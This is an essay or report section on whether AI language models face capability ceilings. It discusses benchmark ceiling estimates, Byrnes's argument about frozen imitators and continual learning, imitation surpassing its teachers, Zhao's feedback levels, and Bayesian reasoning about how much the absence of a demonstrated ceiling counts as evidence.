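We can check their two-technology model, because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Results from early 2026 therefore couldn't distinguish the model from the exponential, but the November update counts against the model, because it reportedly found exponential growth continuing on some capabilities. The model's defenders could reply that the newest models use a third technology, which would preserve the general idea but not the forecast. To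 be testable, a theory of successive technologies has to identify each technology and its expected limit before the results come in. Fifteen data points aren't enough for that, even with only two technologies, and Ge and colleagues write that they lacked the information to divide progress more finely.

### Ceilings that move and ceilings that stay

Repeated estimates of a ceiling can show whether new techniques are raising it. Zhang and colleagues made such estimates using about 5,000 existing evaluations of language models and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that the best models reached at a given amount of pretraining compute, after any further training by their developers. They defined "best" as the 98th percentile and fitted a sigmoid to it, so about 2% of models should score above the curve.

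They then tested the line from each period on models released in the next period. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science questions and two kinds of reasoning, the share of later models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A model's pretraining compute was enough to predict how well its best descendants would do on these benchmarks. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, too many later models scored above the old line. Zhang and colleagues also tested the lines on models released up to March 2026. The lines held for most benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception.

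The difference is easiest to see in small models. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from an estimated 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some tasks have a stable ceiling set by the model's size, while the ceiling on mathematics moves as techniques improve.

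"Stable" here means that knowledge scores barely changed from one period to the next when pretraining compute was held fixed. The rise from 15% to 52% is large, but those estimates for small models hold only the number of parameters fixed, and developers can train a model of the same size on much more text than before. The line is a percentile of existing models, so the finding also reflects what developers had tried.

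Subject to those limits, the stable results are better evidence of a ceiling than any single curve in this section, because thousands of models from many developers did not shift them. But they support only a ceiling for a given amount of pretraining compute, and a developer can raise that ceiling by training a bigger model. For mathematics, even this narrower ceiling was temporary. Zhang and colleagues expect that a new kind of recipe could lift the other lines too, and that an unusual number of new models scoring above them would be the first sign.

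## Arguments from how a method works

Stable scores can show where models have stopped improving, but not why. Some people who expect a ceiling therefore start with how a training method works and argue that it can't produce a certain ability. One of the clearest examples is *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), in which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and research fellow at Astera, argues that an imitator can pick up what others have learned but not the process by which they learned it.

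### An imitator with frozen weights

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because their developers freeze the weights (the model's parameters) before release, and nothing a user says afterwards changes them. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news overview from Transformer in early 2026, compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Simply continuing to train the model on new material causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which the new training overwrites what the model already knew.

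Byrnes has in mind something more demanding than remembering facts. One of the central examples is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games from its own experience. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Training repeatedly compares that estimate with what happened next and corrects the weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

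The bracketed term is the error in the estimate. It equals the reward received, r, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′, minus the original estimate. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Each correction starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a million corrections have to run one after another.

Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as the network learns the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by its own predictions. Byrnes expects it to copy the kinds of play it was trained on, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than the Q-network did. The Q-network improved by changing its weights, but the frozen transformer would have to reproduce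 that whole process in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while it runs. Byrnes thinks a forward pass (one trip through the layers) can't simulate millions of steps of another learning algorithm. Similarly, an LLM might imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but it couldn't imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to building a field nobody has written about.

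In the post, Byrnes takes no position on whether leading LLMs, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, are mainly imitators, and warns readers not to conclude that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. In the comments, however, Byrnes makes two broader claims that do apply to leading LLMs. These are that no training method, including RLVR, can teach a frozen network to do this kind of learning internally, and that LLMs fail when their context is full of interrelated concepts that were absent from training.

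Byrnes also grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed. It could consider every possible program, find that the deep Q-network's own code best explained the moves, and run that code. The obstacle is therefore what a practical transformer can represent, not the goal of imitation. Levoso similarly objected that another of Byrnes's posts blamed imitation learning for LLMs' failure to imitate humans well. Anyone who claims a ceiling of this kind has to specify the architecture as well as the training objective.

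### Learning linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to separate using known concepts from learning new ones. In it, an LLM is trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with everything that depends on linear algebra removed. The LLM is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read at once. Byrnes asks whether it could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further.

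Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't, because the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student learns these concepts over weeks, and her brain changes as she goes, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The LLM's weights stay the same, so each time it writes a token, it has to make sense of the textbook again with the same limited number of layers. Byrnes thinks that even the notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of matrices, wouldn't help.

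Byrnes supports the theory by pointing out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that people doing very original work report that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts. Both observations also fit a weaker theory, in which LLMs can learn new concepts in context but less well than from training.

### From impossible to inefficient

A commenter whom another participant calls Alex raises the most detailed objection. Alex agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thinks continued scaling could plausibly produce real continual learning.

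Alex first argues that the model can write notes. If it works out a good explanation of a matrix and writes it down, later passes can start from that explanation. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems about chains of thought support this argument.

Byrnes replies that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that adding the model's notes only makes it a longer textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch on each pass. But Byrnes concedes that there is a "trivial sense" in which an LLM can do anything through its context window, because it could emulate a general-purpose computer one step at a time. Byrnes claims that this wouldn't happen in any realistic case, so the disagreement is now about what is efficient rather than what is possible.

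Efficiency is a serious problem, as a rough calculation shows. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, so writing out a million 16-bit weights would take about a million tokens. Simulating a million updates by writing out every weight each time would take about a trillion tokens, each requiring a full pass through the transformer. Ordinary code could update the weights directly with a tiny fraction of the computation. The trillion-token estimate assumes that the model copies the learning algorithm exactly, and a model that found a more compact way to learn the same things might need far fewer tokens.

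Alex expects RL to push models towards such shortcuts. It could reward a model for writing explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, and for noticing when an explanation hasn't worked and trying another. Another commenter adds that longer training tasks put more pressure on models to learn during a task. Alex admits that RL is quite inefficient at this and that developers might need purpose-built learning algorithms. But Alex thinks it is hard to rule out every way such an expressive system might learn when developers apply a lot of optimisation to it. The learning could be messy and slow, but human progress in linear algebra was also messy and slow.

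One commenter trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a simple algorithm for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the commenter reports that the network kept learning until step 100. The algorithm only has to track how often it has tried each machine and how much each has paid, so the network's success is compatible with Byrnes's claim about algorithms that update millions of weights. The result suggests, though, that the difficulty of imitating a learner depends on how much the learner has to store.

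Another commenter, glazgogabgolab, cited experiments in which a network imitated the training history of an RL agent and then seemed to learn on its own. Byrnes asked for a stricter test, in which researchers cut off the training data while the agent is still improving and check whether the network then beats everything it saw. Otherwise, the network may only have copied the agent's best strategy. glazgogabgolab conceded having misread the graph that had seemed to show a network passing this test, and became less confident about the other results. The test would take far fewer resources than the linear algebra experiment, and a clear success would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

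A commenter asked whether the same argument would once have ruled out eight-hour programming tasks. Byrnes answered that those tasks require no real learning from a model that has seen billions of lines of code, just as a person who had read code day and night for a century could do them from existing knowledge. That answer is reasonable, but it means that rising time horizons on ordinary tasks can't refute the theory. Refuting it would require success on tasks built on concepts absent from training.

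Finally, Alex argues that an LLM that could never have invented linear algebra might still automate AI research. The field already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, and many improvements may need few new ones. Byrnes's argument could therefore be right about new fields of science and still give little reason to expect AI development to stall.

### Attempts at the holdout experiment

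A holdout experiment keeps some material out of training to test how a model handles it. Byrnes knew of nobody who had tried the linear algebra version, but some researchers have trained models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English written before 1931. It was still among the largest models of its kind as of September 2026, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

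Byrnes's test won't work on Talkie as stated, because linear algebra is older than 1930. But modern programming languages are newer, so Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn Python from a few examples in the context window. They gave each model 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and compared it with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The old-text models did much worse, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was either a simple one-liner or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

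That edit suggests some grasp of inverse functions. But finding one useful edit in 100 attempts is very different from mastering many new concepts that build on one another, so Byrnes can accept the result. Alex can point to the improvement with scale. A better experiment would take two copies of a model trained on old text, give one the textbooks in context, train the other on the same books, and compare them at several model sizes. If the first copy's scores stayed near zero while the second learned the subject, the result would strongly support Byrnes's explanation. If both failed, the base model might be too weak.

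The amount of old text available is a limitation. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Scanning errors also make old text less useful. In their tests, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave 30% of the performance per unit of computing power of training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model trained only on text from before linear algebra would have even less to learn from. Filtering modern text instead would leave more data, but linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics and computing, so removing everything that depends on it would damage the model in other ways.

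Later knowledge also gets into the training data. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War despite a filter meant to remove anachronisms. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025, checking how improbable the model rates each description and whether it can recall the event. The paper notes that even a correct answer about an early event might come from a modern account that slipped into the data. A mathematical idea could leak in the same way and would be harder to detect than a president's name. Researchers can't avoid the problem by telling a modern model to pretend it is 1850, since such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments*.

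A looser test uses scientific papers published after a model's training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on research questions drawn from 30 papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and the newer papers may have been harder. Most new papers also use old concepts, so the drop is weaker evidence that models can't learn anything new than that they do better on familiar material.

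### Ways around the obstacle

An argument from mechanism is useful to forecasters even if it proves nothing, because it identifies a specific obstacle and they can then look for developments that would get around it. If the obstacle is frozen weights, they can watch for methods that don't need weight changes or that make them safely.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model can keep learning if, at the end of each task, it writes short notes to keep in its context window and longer documentation to look up when needed. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, each task needs half of them, and the model does ten tasks a day, adding 1,000 tokens of notes each time. The notes would fill the other half in 50 days, or in 500 days if the model can compress them tenfold. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them.

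The post also describes how to train this skill, which makes Alex's suggestion about RL more concrete. A fresh copy of the model would receive the notes and attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on both copies' scores, with a penalty for long notes. The author hasn't tested the scheme, and accepts that the model's general intelligence would improve only with the next release. Notes may be enough for an assistant that needs to know a company's habits, but Byrnes is asking about new ways of thinking. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that learning in context probably recombines representations the model already has, which is a reason to doubt that context can supply new ways of thinking.

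Other researchers are trying to change weights after release. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it encounters surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning approach, published in November 2025, lets some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new learning is less likely to erase old learning. Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

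In February 2026 the company Sakana presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra weights for an LLM, with no separate training run. A commenter named mishka offered it to Byrnes as evidence of rapid progress, and Byrnes called the idea cool but not "real" continual learning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone further in practice by retraining its model on data from real use as often as every five hours. The model's weights therefore don't stay frozen, although frequent updates don't by themselves show that a model is building new concepts.

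Most benchmarks measure what a model can do at one point in time, so it is hard to tell how far any of this has progressed. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley who works on tests of learning ability, complains that the field discusses how smart agents are rather than how much they learn. When researchers tested several methods on the same sequence of changing tasks, no method did best at everything. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but got worse on later tasks. Online RL handled changed facts best, but noisy rewards could disrupt it.

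Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning sooner or later, using explicit weight updates. The remaining disagreement is over whether LLMs can generate their own training material. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful new concepts and train themselves on them, but says that such a set-up would count as a true continual learning algorithm, so the argument about frozen imitators doesn't apply to it. When a commenter challenged that doubt, Byrnes answered that time would tell. Another commenter agrees that learning in context won't be enough, but reports that relying on this view has made their predictions worse. They now lean towards betting that small changes, such as occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning, will be enough.

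### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

A system trained to imitate people can become better than they are, so the simpler argument from mechanism that imitation rules this out is false as a general rule. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on records of human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500.

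The models did this by averaging out mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move and the other 60% split evenly between three bad ones. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. If it picks moves at those rates, it plays like the average player. But researchers can lower the temperature, τ, a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest choices:

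$$p_\tau(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a sampling temperature (τ) of 1, the chess model finds the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.25 it finds it 84% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. This improvement depends on different players making different mistakes, and requires no new chess knowledge. If most players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more often. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no comparable gain, so the method doesn't keep working at every skill level.

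*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu et al., 2025) distinguishes this averaging from two other ways a model can surpass every expert it imitates. The model can learn from experts in different fields and use the right expertise for each question, which makes it better overall than any of them. It can also combine facts that no single expert knew together. Neither obviously leads to a new field of science.

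The training objective doesn't limit a model to human ability either. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors. To predict the factors, a model that has read only the product must factor it, which is much harder. It may never learn to, but its loss would fall if it did. Demski's suggestion that pretraining can reach only what people produce in quantity is therefore a guess about what models learn in practice, not a consequence of the objective.

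### Feedback as the limit

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, looks for the limit in the task instead of the model. On this account, progress depends mainly on what kind of feedback a learner can get, and a bigger model can't make up for feedback that doesn't exist. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels:

| Level | Feedback | Zhao's prediction for scaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None that separates right from wrong | Impossible | The halting problem |
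| 1 | The target shifts in response to the learner | Unstable | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Informative but noisy | Depends on the data | Spam detection |
| 3 | Wrong ideas eventually fail, but nothing confirms the right one | Improves without confirmation | Program testing |
| 4 | Immediate and certain | Predictable | Checking a formal proof |

At level 2, a learner can make up for noise with more data. It takes about 6,800 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with a 5% chance of error. At level 0, no amount of data helps. Programming does well because it combines level 3 learning from examples with level 4 checks. A compiler can often point to the faulty line, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives one bit for the whole program. Zhao gives the same explanation for the success of RL-trained reasoning models, which start from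 pretraining and then practise on problems with reliable checkers.

Under the theory, tasks at higher levels should improve more predictably with scale when architecture and the amount of data are held equal. Zhao says a systematic exception would count against the framework. One advantage of the levels is that a forecaster can assign them before seeing any scores. But developers have put a great deal of effort into programming, partly because it is valuable to them, and Zhao doesn't consider whether that effort could explain the pattern, only whether the amount of data could.

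A low level doesn't always imply a low score. Zhao uses the halting problem as the example of level 0, but also reports that automated tools determined whether each of 2,057 benchmark programs would stop, and that LLMs have reached comparable accuracy on the same benchmarks. The impossibility proof covers all programs, including those without the regular patterns found in programs people write. A forecaster who uses the hierarchy as a ceiling therefore has to classify the cases that come up in practice.

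Zhao's paper also contradicts itself on mathematics. One passage says that systems based on statistical prediction "cannot prove mathematical theorems", while another places theorem proving in Lean at level 4 and predicts reliable progress there. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with the second passage. Zhao could defend the first by saying that the model only searches for a proof and the checker verifies it. But then the limit applies only to a model working without a checker, and developers can remove it by adding one.

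Byrnes notes that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed, so success with Lean doesn't show that AI could make progress in fields where nobody has built a checker. METR found weak results on work that needs judgement, which fits that concern. Zhao's theory implies that better feedback, such as a reliable way to score research ideas, should speed up progress on such work even without a larger model. If models improved just as steadily without better feedback, that would be evidence against the theory.

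## How much the lack of a demonstrated ceiling counts as evidence

Theorems, failed attempts, fitted curves and arguments from mechanism have left most of the important questions about ceilings open. Some people take this as a sign that there is no ceiling, since many researchers have looked for one without finding anything conclusive, while others reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Which side is right depends on how likely researchers were to find a ceiling if there was one.

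### Trials that were too small

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), the medical statisticians Altman and Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. In one of their examples, researchers compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had only 100. Even if the treatments had differed by enough to matter to doctors, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

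That conclusion had almost no support. The usual significance test finds a significant difference about 5% of the time when two treatments are equally good, so the trial had about a 95% chance of finding none whether or not the difference was real.

Altman and Bland's other main example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant effect, and doctors were slow to appreciate the drug's value. The pooled trials showed that treatment of this kind cut deaths by 22%. Weak arguments for a ceiling might add up in the same way. If they are independent, several of them together can make a ceiling likely even though none demonstrates it, so the lack of a demonstrated ceiling doesn't mean there is no evidence for one.

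The slogan stops being useful once the search is thorough. In a blog post for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, Martin Burton writes that researchers who find no detectable difference in a large body of evidence from many patients can conclude that, for practical purposes, the treatment "does not work", because any remaining effect must be trivially small.

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by comparing how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. In his main example, if finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be at least slight evidence against it. This follows because a person's present confidence in a hypothesis is the average of what it would be after finding the evidence and after not finding it, weighted by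 the chance of each. If one of those is higher than the present value, the other must be lower. But few animals leave fossils, so the missing intermediate is very weak evidence.

Another philosopher, replying to Sober, suggested reading the slogan more narrowly, to mean that absence of evidence may be a reason to change one's mind but isn't *objective* evidence. Objective evidence requires probabilities that don't depend on who is judging. This reading suits AI ceilings well, because there is no agreed figure for how likely researchers were to have found a ceiling by now.

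### From "unproved" to "false"

The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. An optimist argues this way by saying that LLMs won't stall because nobody has shown that they will, and a sceptic by saying that LLMs can't found a new science because nobody has shown that they can. When a question is open, the same reasoning supports both answers, so it can't be a good reason to believe either.

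A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that LLM algorithms would become 100,000 times more efficient by 2027. Nobody knows how little computation a language model needs, but the critic saw a "cavernous gap" between admitting that and treating a 100,000-fold gain as realistic.

An inference from a failed search is different because it moves a probability by an amount that depends on the search. Let H be the claim that a ceiling exists below level L, and p the probability a forecaster gave H before anyone looked. Let d be the chance that the search so far would have demonstrated the ceiling if it existed. If researchers never "demonstrate" a ceiling that isn't there, Bayes' theorem gives

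$$P(H\mid\text{no demonstration})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

In terms of odds, the search multiplies the odds of a ceiling by 1 − d. The table gives the probability of a ceiling after an unsuccessful search:

| Probability before the search | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 64% |

How far the lack of a demonstrated ceiling should lower a forecast depends on d, the chance that the search would have demonstrated a ceiling if one existed. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that there is a ceiling ends at 47% if the search was poor (d = 0.1) and at 17% if it was good (d = 0.8). If two people both start at 50% and disagree about what the lack of a demonstration means, they therefore disagree about d. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is close to the truth when d is 0.1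 but badly misleading when d is 0.8.

The number of searches matters only if they are independent. Ten independent searches, each with a d of 0.1, would together lower the probability of a ceiling from 50% to 26%. But if all ten groups train similar small models on similar data, they will tend to miss the same things, and the ten searches may provide little more evidence than one.

### What sets d for a training method

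Even if a distant ceiling were real, researchers would probably have little evidence of it, because experiments far below a ceiling look much the same whether or not it exists. For example, when an exponential curve has grown to a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve that started out with it is only 9% lower, a gap too small to detect in noisy scores.

Even if the scores flatten, another recipe may still do better, as Khatri and colleagues found when they changed the precision of some numbers. Flattening in one recipe after another would make a ceiling more likely, but ruling out the untried recipes would take something close to a proof. The proofs so far cover either restricted set-ups, such as a transformer that has to answer immediately, or limits that humans also have. Theorists have few tools for bounding what training can find, so a real ceiling could go unproved for a long time.

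The most informative experiments are also private. In *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Nesov discussed the finding that RL raises a model's score when the model gets few attempts but lowers it when the model gets many. He took this to suggest that no amount of such training would get a model past what its base model could do with somewhere between 50 and 400 attempts. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this looked clearly false for competitive programming, because OpenAI's o3 with 50 submissions had beaten its predecessor o1 with 10,000, and o1 was presumably already much better than its base model. He guessed that the researchers who reported the finding hadn't used the best methods.

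Nesov answered that o3 probably started from a better base model than o1 did. Nesov roughly estimated that o1 with 10,000 attempts might match its base model with 400, and that o3 with 50 attempts might match its own base model with 100. A better base model could then explain o3's lead even if RL never takes a model beyond what its base model can do. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the base models' scores. Instead, outsiders had to guess which base model o3 used from o3's price and knowledge cutoff.

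Incentives lower d further. A company that is raising money on the expectation of progress has little reason to publish a training run that plateaued. Academics do have a reason to publish surprising limits, but they can mostly look for them only in the smaller models they can afford to train. Some sceptics also keep their arguments to themselves. One forum writer, who predicted in February 2024 that scaled-up LLMs wouldn't be AGI, declines to explain why. The writer thinks that progress towards AGI is bad and that LLMs contribute little to it, so it is probably somewhat good that money goes to LLMs rather than elsewhere. Byrnes also generally avoids arguing about whether LLMs will scale to AGI, because spreading the arguments might be dangerous.

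Demonstrating a ceiling requires at least four things. Models have to get close enough to the ceiling for it to show, someone has to run the right test or attempt the right proof, the result has to rule out other explanations, and someone has to publish it. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance that a real ceiling would have been demonstrated (d) is about 6%, and a forecaster who started with a 50% probability of a ceiling should only drop to 48%. If each has an 80% chance, d is still only 41%, and the forecaster should drop to 37%. These percentages are invented, but they show how several ordinary obstacles together can make the lack of a demonstration weak evidence.

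For narrow claims, d can be high. Anyone who suspected that a single threshold unit couldn't compute XOR could prove it in a few lines of algebra, so d was close to 1. Khatri and colleagues could also expect to notice if their recipe stalled early, because they tested it often throughout a very long run. But d is close to 0 for the claim that no text-trained model could found a new science, whatever its data, size or recipe, because nobody has a test that would demonstrate this even if it were true. The lack of a demonstration should therefore leave a forecaster's probability for that claim almost unchanged, whether it started at 10% or 90%.

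### Accepting a weak demonstration

The formula assumed that nobody ever demonstrates a ceiling that isn't there. The history of neural networks doesn't support that assumption. Let f be the chance that researchers would announce a convincing-looking ceiling if none existed. After such an announcement,

$$P(H\mid\text{announcement})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

where d is now the chance of an announcement if the ceiling is real. Take p = 50% and d = 0.1. If f is 0.01, the announcement raises the probability of a ceiling to 91%. If f is 0.05, it reaches only 67%, and if f is also 0.1, it stays at 50%.

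Real ceilings are hard to demonstrate, so even a modest rate of false demonstrations (f) can make an announcement nearly worthless. The same researchers may be right to demand little evidence when the chance of demonstrating a real ceiling (d) is high and a lot when it is low. For claims about a whole training method, d is low while f is not. Marín, for example, found a flat score in two model families and published it under a title that suggests a limit of the method. To lower f, researchers can vary the recipe, check that the problems are solvable, and give the model more tokens and tools before they conclude that it can't do something.

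People can also overreact when a supposed demonstration of a ceiling turns out to be flawed. Models' scores on some river-crossing puzzles in Apple's experiment looked like evidence for a ceiling until Lawsen pointed out that those puzzles were unsolvable. A forecaster who had updated on the scores should then have returned to their earlier probability, but not gone below it, because a model's failure to solve an impossible puzzle isn't evidence that it can solve possible ones.

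### Passing a level

A successful scale-up gives a different kind of evidence from a failed search. If a method still makes real gains after a tenfold increase in compute, the forecaster can reject every claim that the gains would stop before that point, without having to estimate d.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that the gains will stop somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of compute (ten successive tenfold increases) and considers each equally likely. The chance that they stop in the first is 1 in 10. If the method gets through k of them, the ceiling must lie in one of the 10 − k that remain, so

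$$P(\text{gains stop in the next one}\mid k\text{ passed})=\frac{1}{10-k}$$

After six successes, the chance that the gains stop in the seventh order of magnitude is 1 in 4.

After six successes, the forecaster should consider the next step riskier than the first. The forecaster was sure that a ceiling existed and has now eliminated six of the ten places it could have been. The remaining four share all the probability, so the chance that the ceiling lies in the next order of magnitude has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4. The forecaster should also become more confident about distant levels. Gains continue through the ninth order of magnitude only if the ceiling lies in the tenth, and the chance of that has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 because the method has only three more steps to get through instead of nine.

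Confidence in a distant level always rises in this way, whatever the prior. The probability of getting through nine steps, given success in six, is

$$P(\text{nine}\mid\text{six})=\frac{P(\text{nine})}{P(\text{six})}$$

which is larger than P(nine) whenever success in the first six was uncertain. The risk at the next step depends on the prior, as four examples show:

| Belief at the start | Gains stop in the next step: at the start → after six | Gains continue through the ninth: at the start → after six |
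|---|---|---|
| A ceiling is certain and equally likely in each of ten steps | 10% → 25% | 10% → 25% |
| There is a 50% chance of no ceiling in the ten steps; otherwise each step is equally likely | 5% → 7% | 55% → 79% |
| Every step has a 10% risk, whatever came before | 10% → 10% | 39% → 73% |
| The risk per step is either 30% or 2%, and each is equally likely | 16% → 5% | 44% → 87% |

In the last row, the risk falls because six successes would be unusual if each step had a 30% chance of failure, so the forecaster comes to believe in the 2% figure. Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has, rests on a prior of this kind. Someone who argues that a long run of success makes a stall "overdue" is assuming something like the first row, while someone who takes the same run as a sign of safety is assuming something like the last. Neither can use the record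 of successes to show which assumption is right, so they have to defend their assumptions on other grounds, such as a physical limit or a known shortage.

It can also be hard to tell which method has passed a level. A chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3 plots scores on the mathematics competition AIME against the compute used for RL. The scores rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. But the first three orders of magnitude come from o1's training and the last from o3's. If Nesov is right that o3 had a newer base model, the last step changed both the base model and the amount of RL compute. The gain would still refute a claim that RL-trained models in general had reached their limit, but not a claim about RL on o1's base model. The test also had little room left to measure improvement, since at 15 points per tenfold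 increase a model would reach 100% before the end of the next one.

### "I don't rule it out"

Forecasters often say they don't rule something out when a question is open. In a LessWrong discussion under a post by Byrnes, one commenter explained what they meant by the phrase. They described a scenario in which companies scale LLMs to 10²⁹ operations of training compute within a few years and get a clunky system that is just good enough to develop a better AI architecture in another year or two. The commenter couldn't find any argument that might make them "mostly confident" that this would fail.

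Byrnes had been writing about a future in which AGI doesn't come from LLMs, and thought the commenter considered that future unlikely. The commenter clarified that they instead doubted that anyone could know *today* that LLMs will very likely fail to reach AGI. They thought the experiment could go either way, and that nobody could be confident about the result before running it.

The first claim is about what LLMs will do, and the second is about what arguments are available now. Someone could think that LLMs will probably stall but that nobody can show it yet. Byrnes seems to hold roughly this view, expecting LLMs to plateau before transformative AI while adding, "but, well, who knows, I guess." So neither of them rules LLMs out, and we can't tell from the phrase how far apart their forecasts are.

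By itself, "I don't rule it out" gives only a lower bound on the speaker's probability. If ruling something out means giving it a probability below 1%, the phrase is consistent with anything from 1% to 100%. Someone at 5% uses it to mean that the thing is unlikely but conceivable, while someone at 95% may use it out of politeness or caution. If both think d is close to zero, the lack of a demonstrated ceiling gives neither a reason to move towards the other.

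Saying that no ceiling has been demonstrated is a reasonable answer to someone who claims to have proved one. The forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* concludes that "we can't just rule it out as impossible" that LLMs trained on next-token prediction learn general reasoning. It cites a paper showing that LLMs can in principle carry out any computation. That removes one reason for thinking general reasoning impossible, but it doesn't make it probable, because a model that could run a program may never learn to. As evidence on the other side, the post reports that LLMs at the time failed badly at puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, and that even the largest models scored almost nothing when researchers disguised the puzzles.

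Sceptics have a matching phrase, "there's no guarantee". Someone wrote to Byrnes that AI winters, periods of little progress or funding, have lasted as long as 30 years, and that there is no guarantee AI won't stall again. Byrnes agreed that there is no guarantee, but replied that "that's the wrong threshold". Continued progress isn't guaranteed whether the chance of a stall is 5% or 95%, but those chances call for very different plans.

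Acting on a possibility can require far less evidence than believing it. Altman and Bland questioned whether a lack of clear evidence could justify inaction on public health, citing the possible spread of "mad cow disease" from cattle as one example. Seven months later, the British government announced that the disease had probably infected people. Byrnes remarks that many alignment researchers who don't expect AGI to come from outside LLMs still give that more than a 10% chance, which is enough to make planning for it worthwhile. People who disagree about how likely it is can therefore still agree to plan for it.

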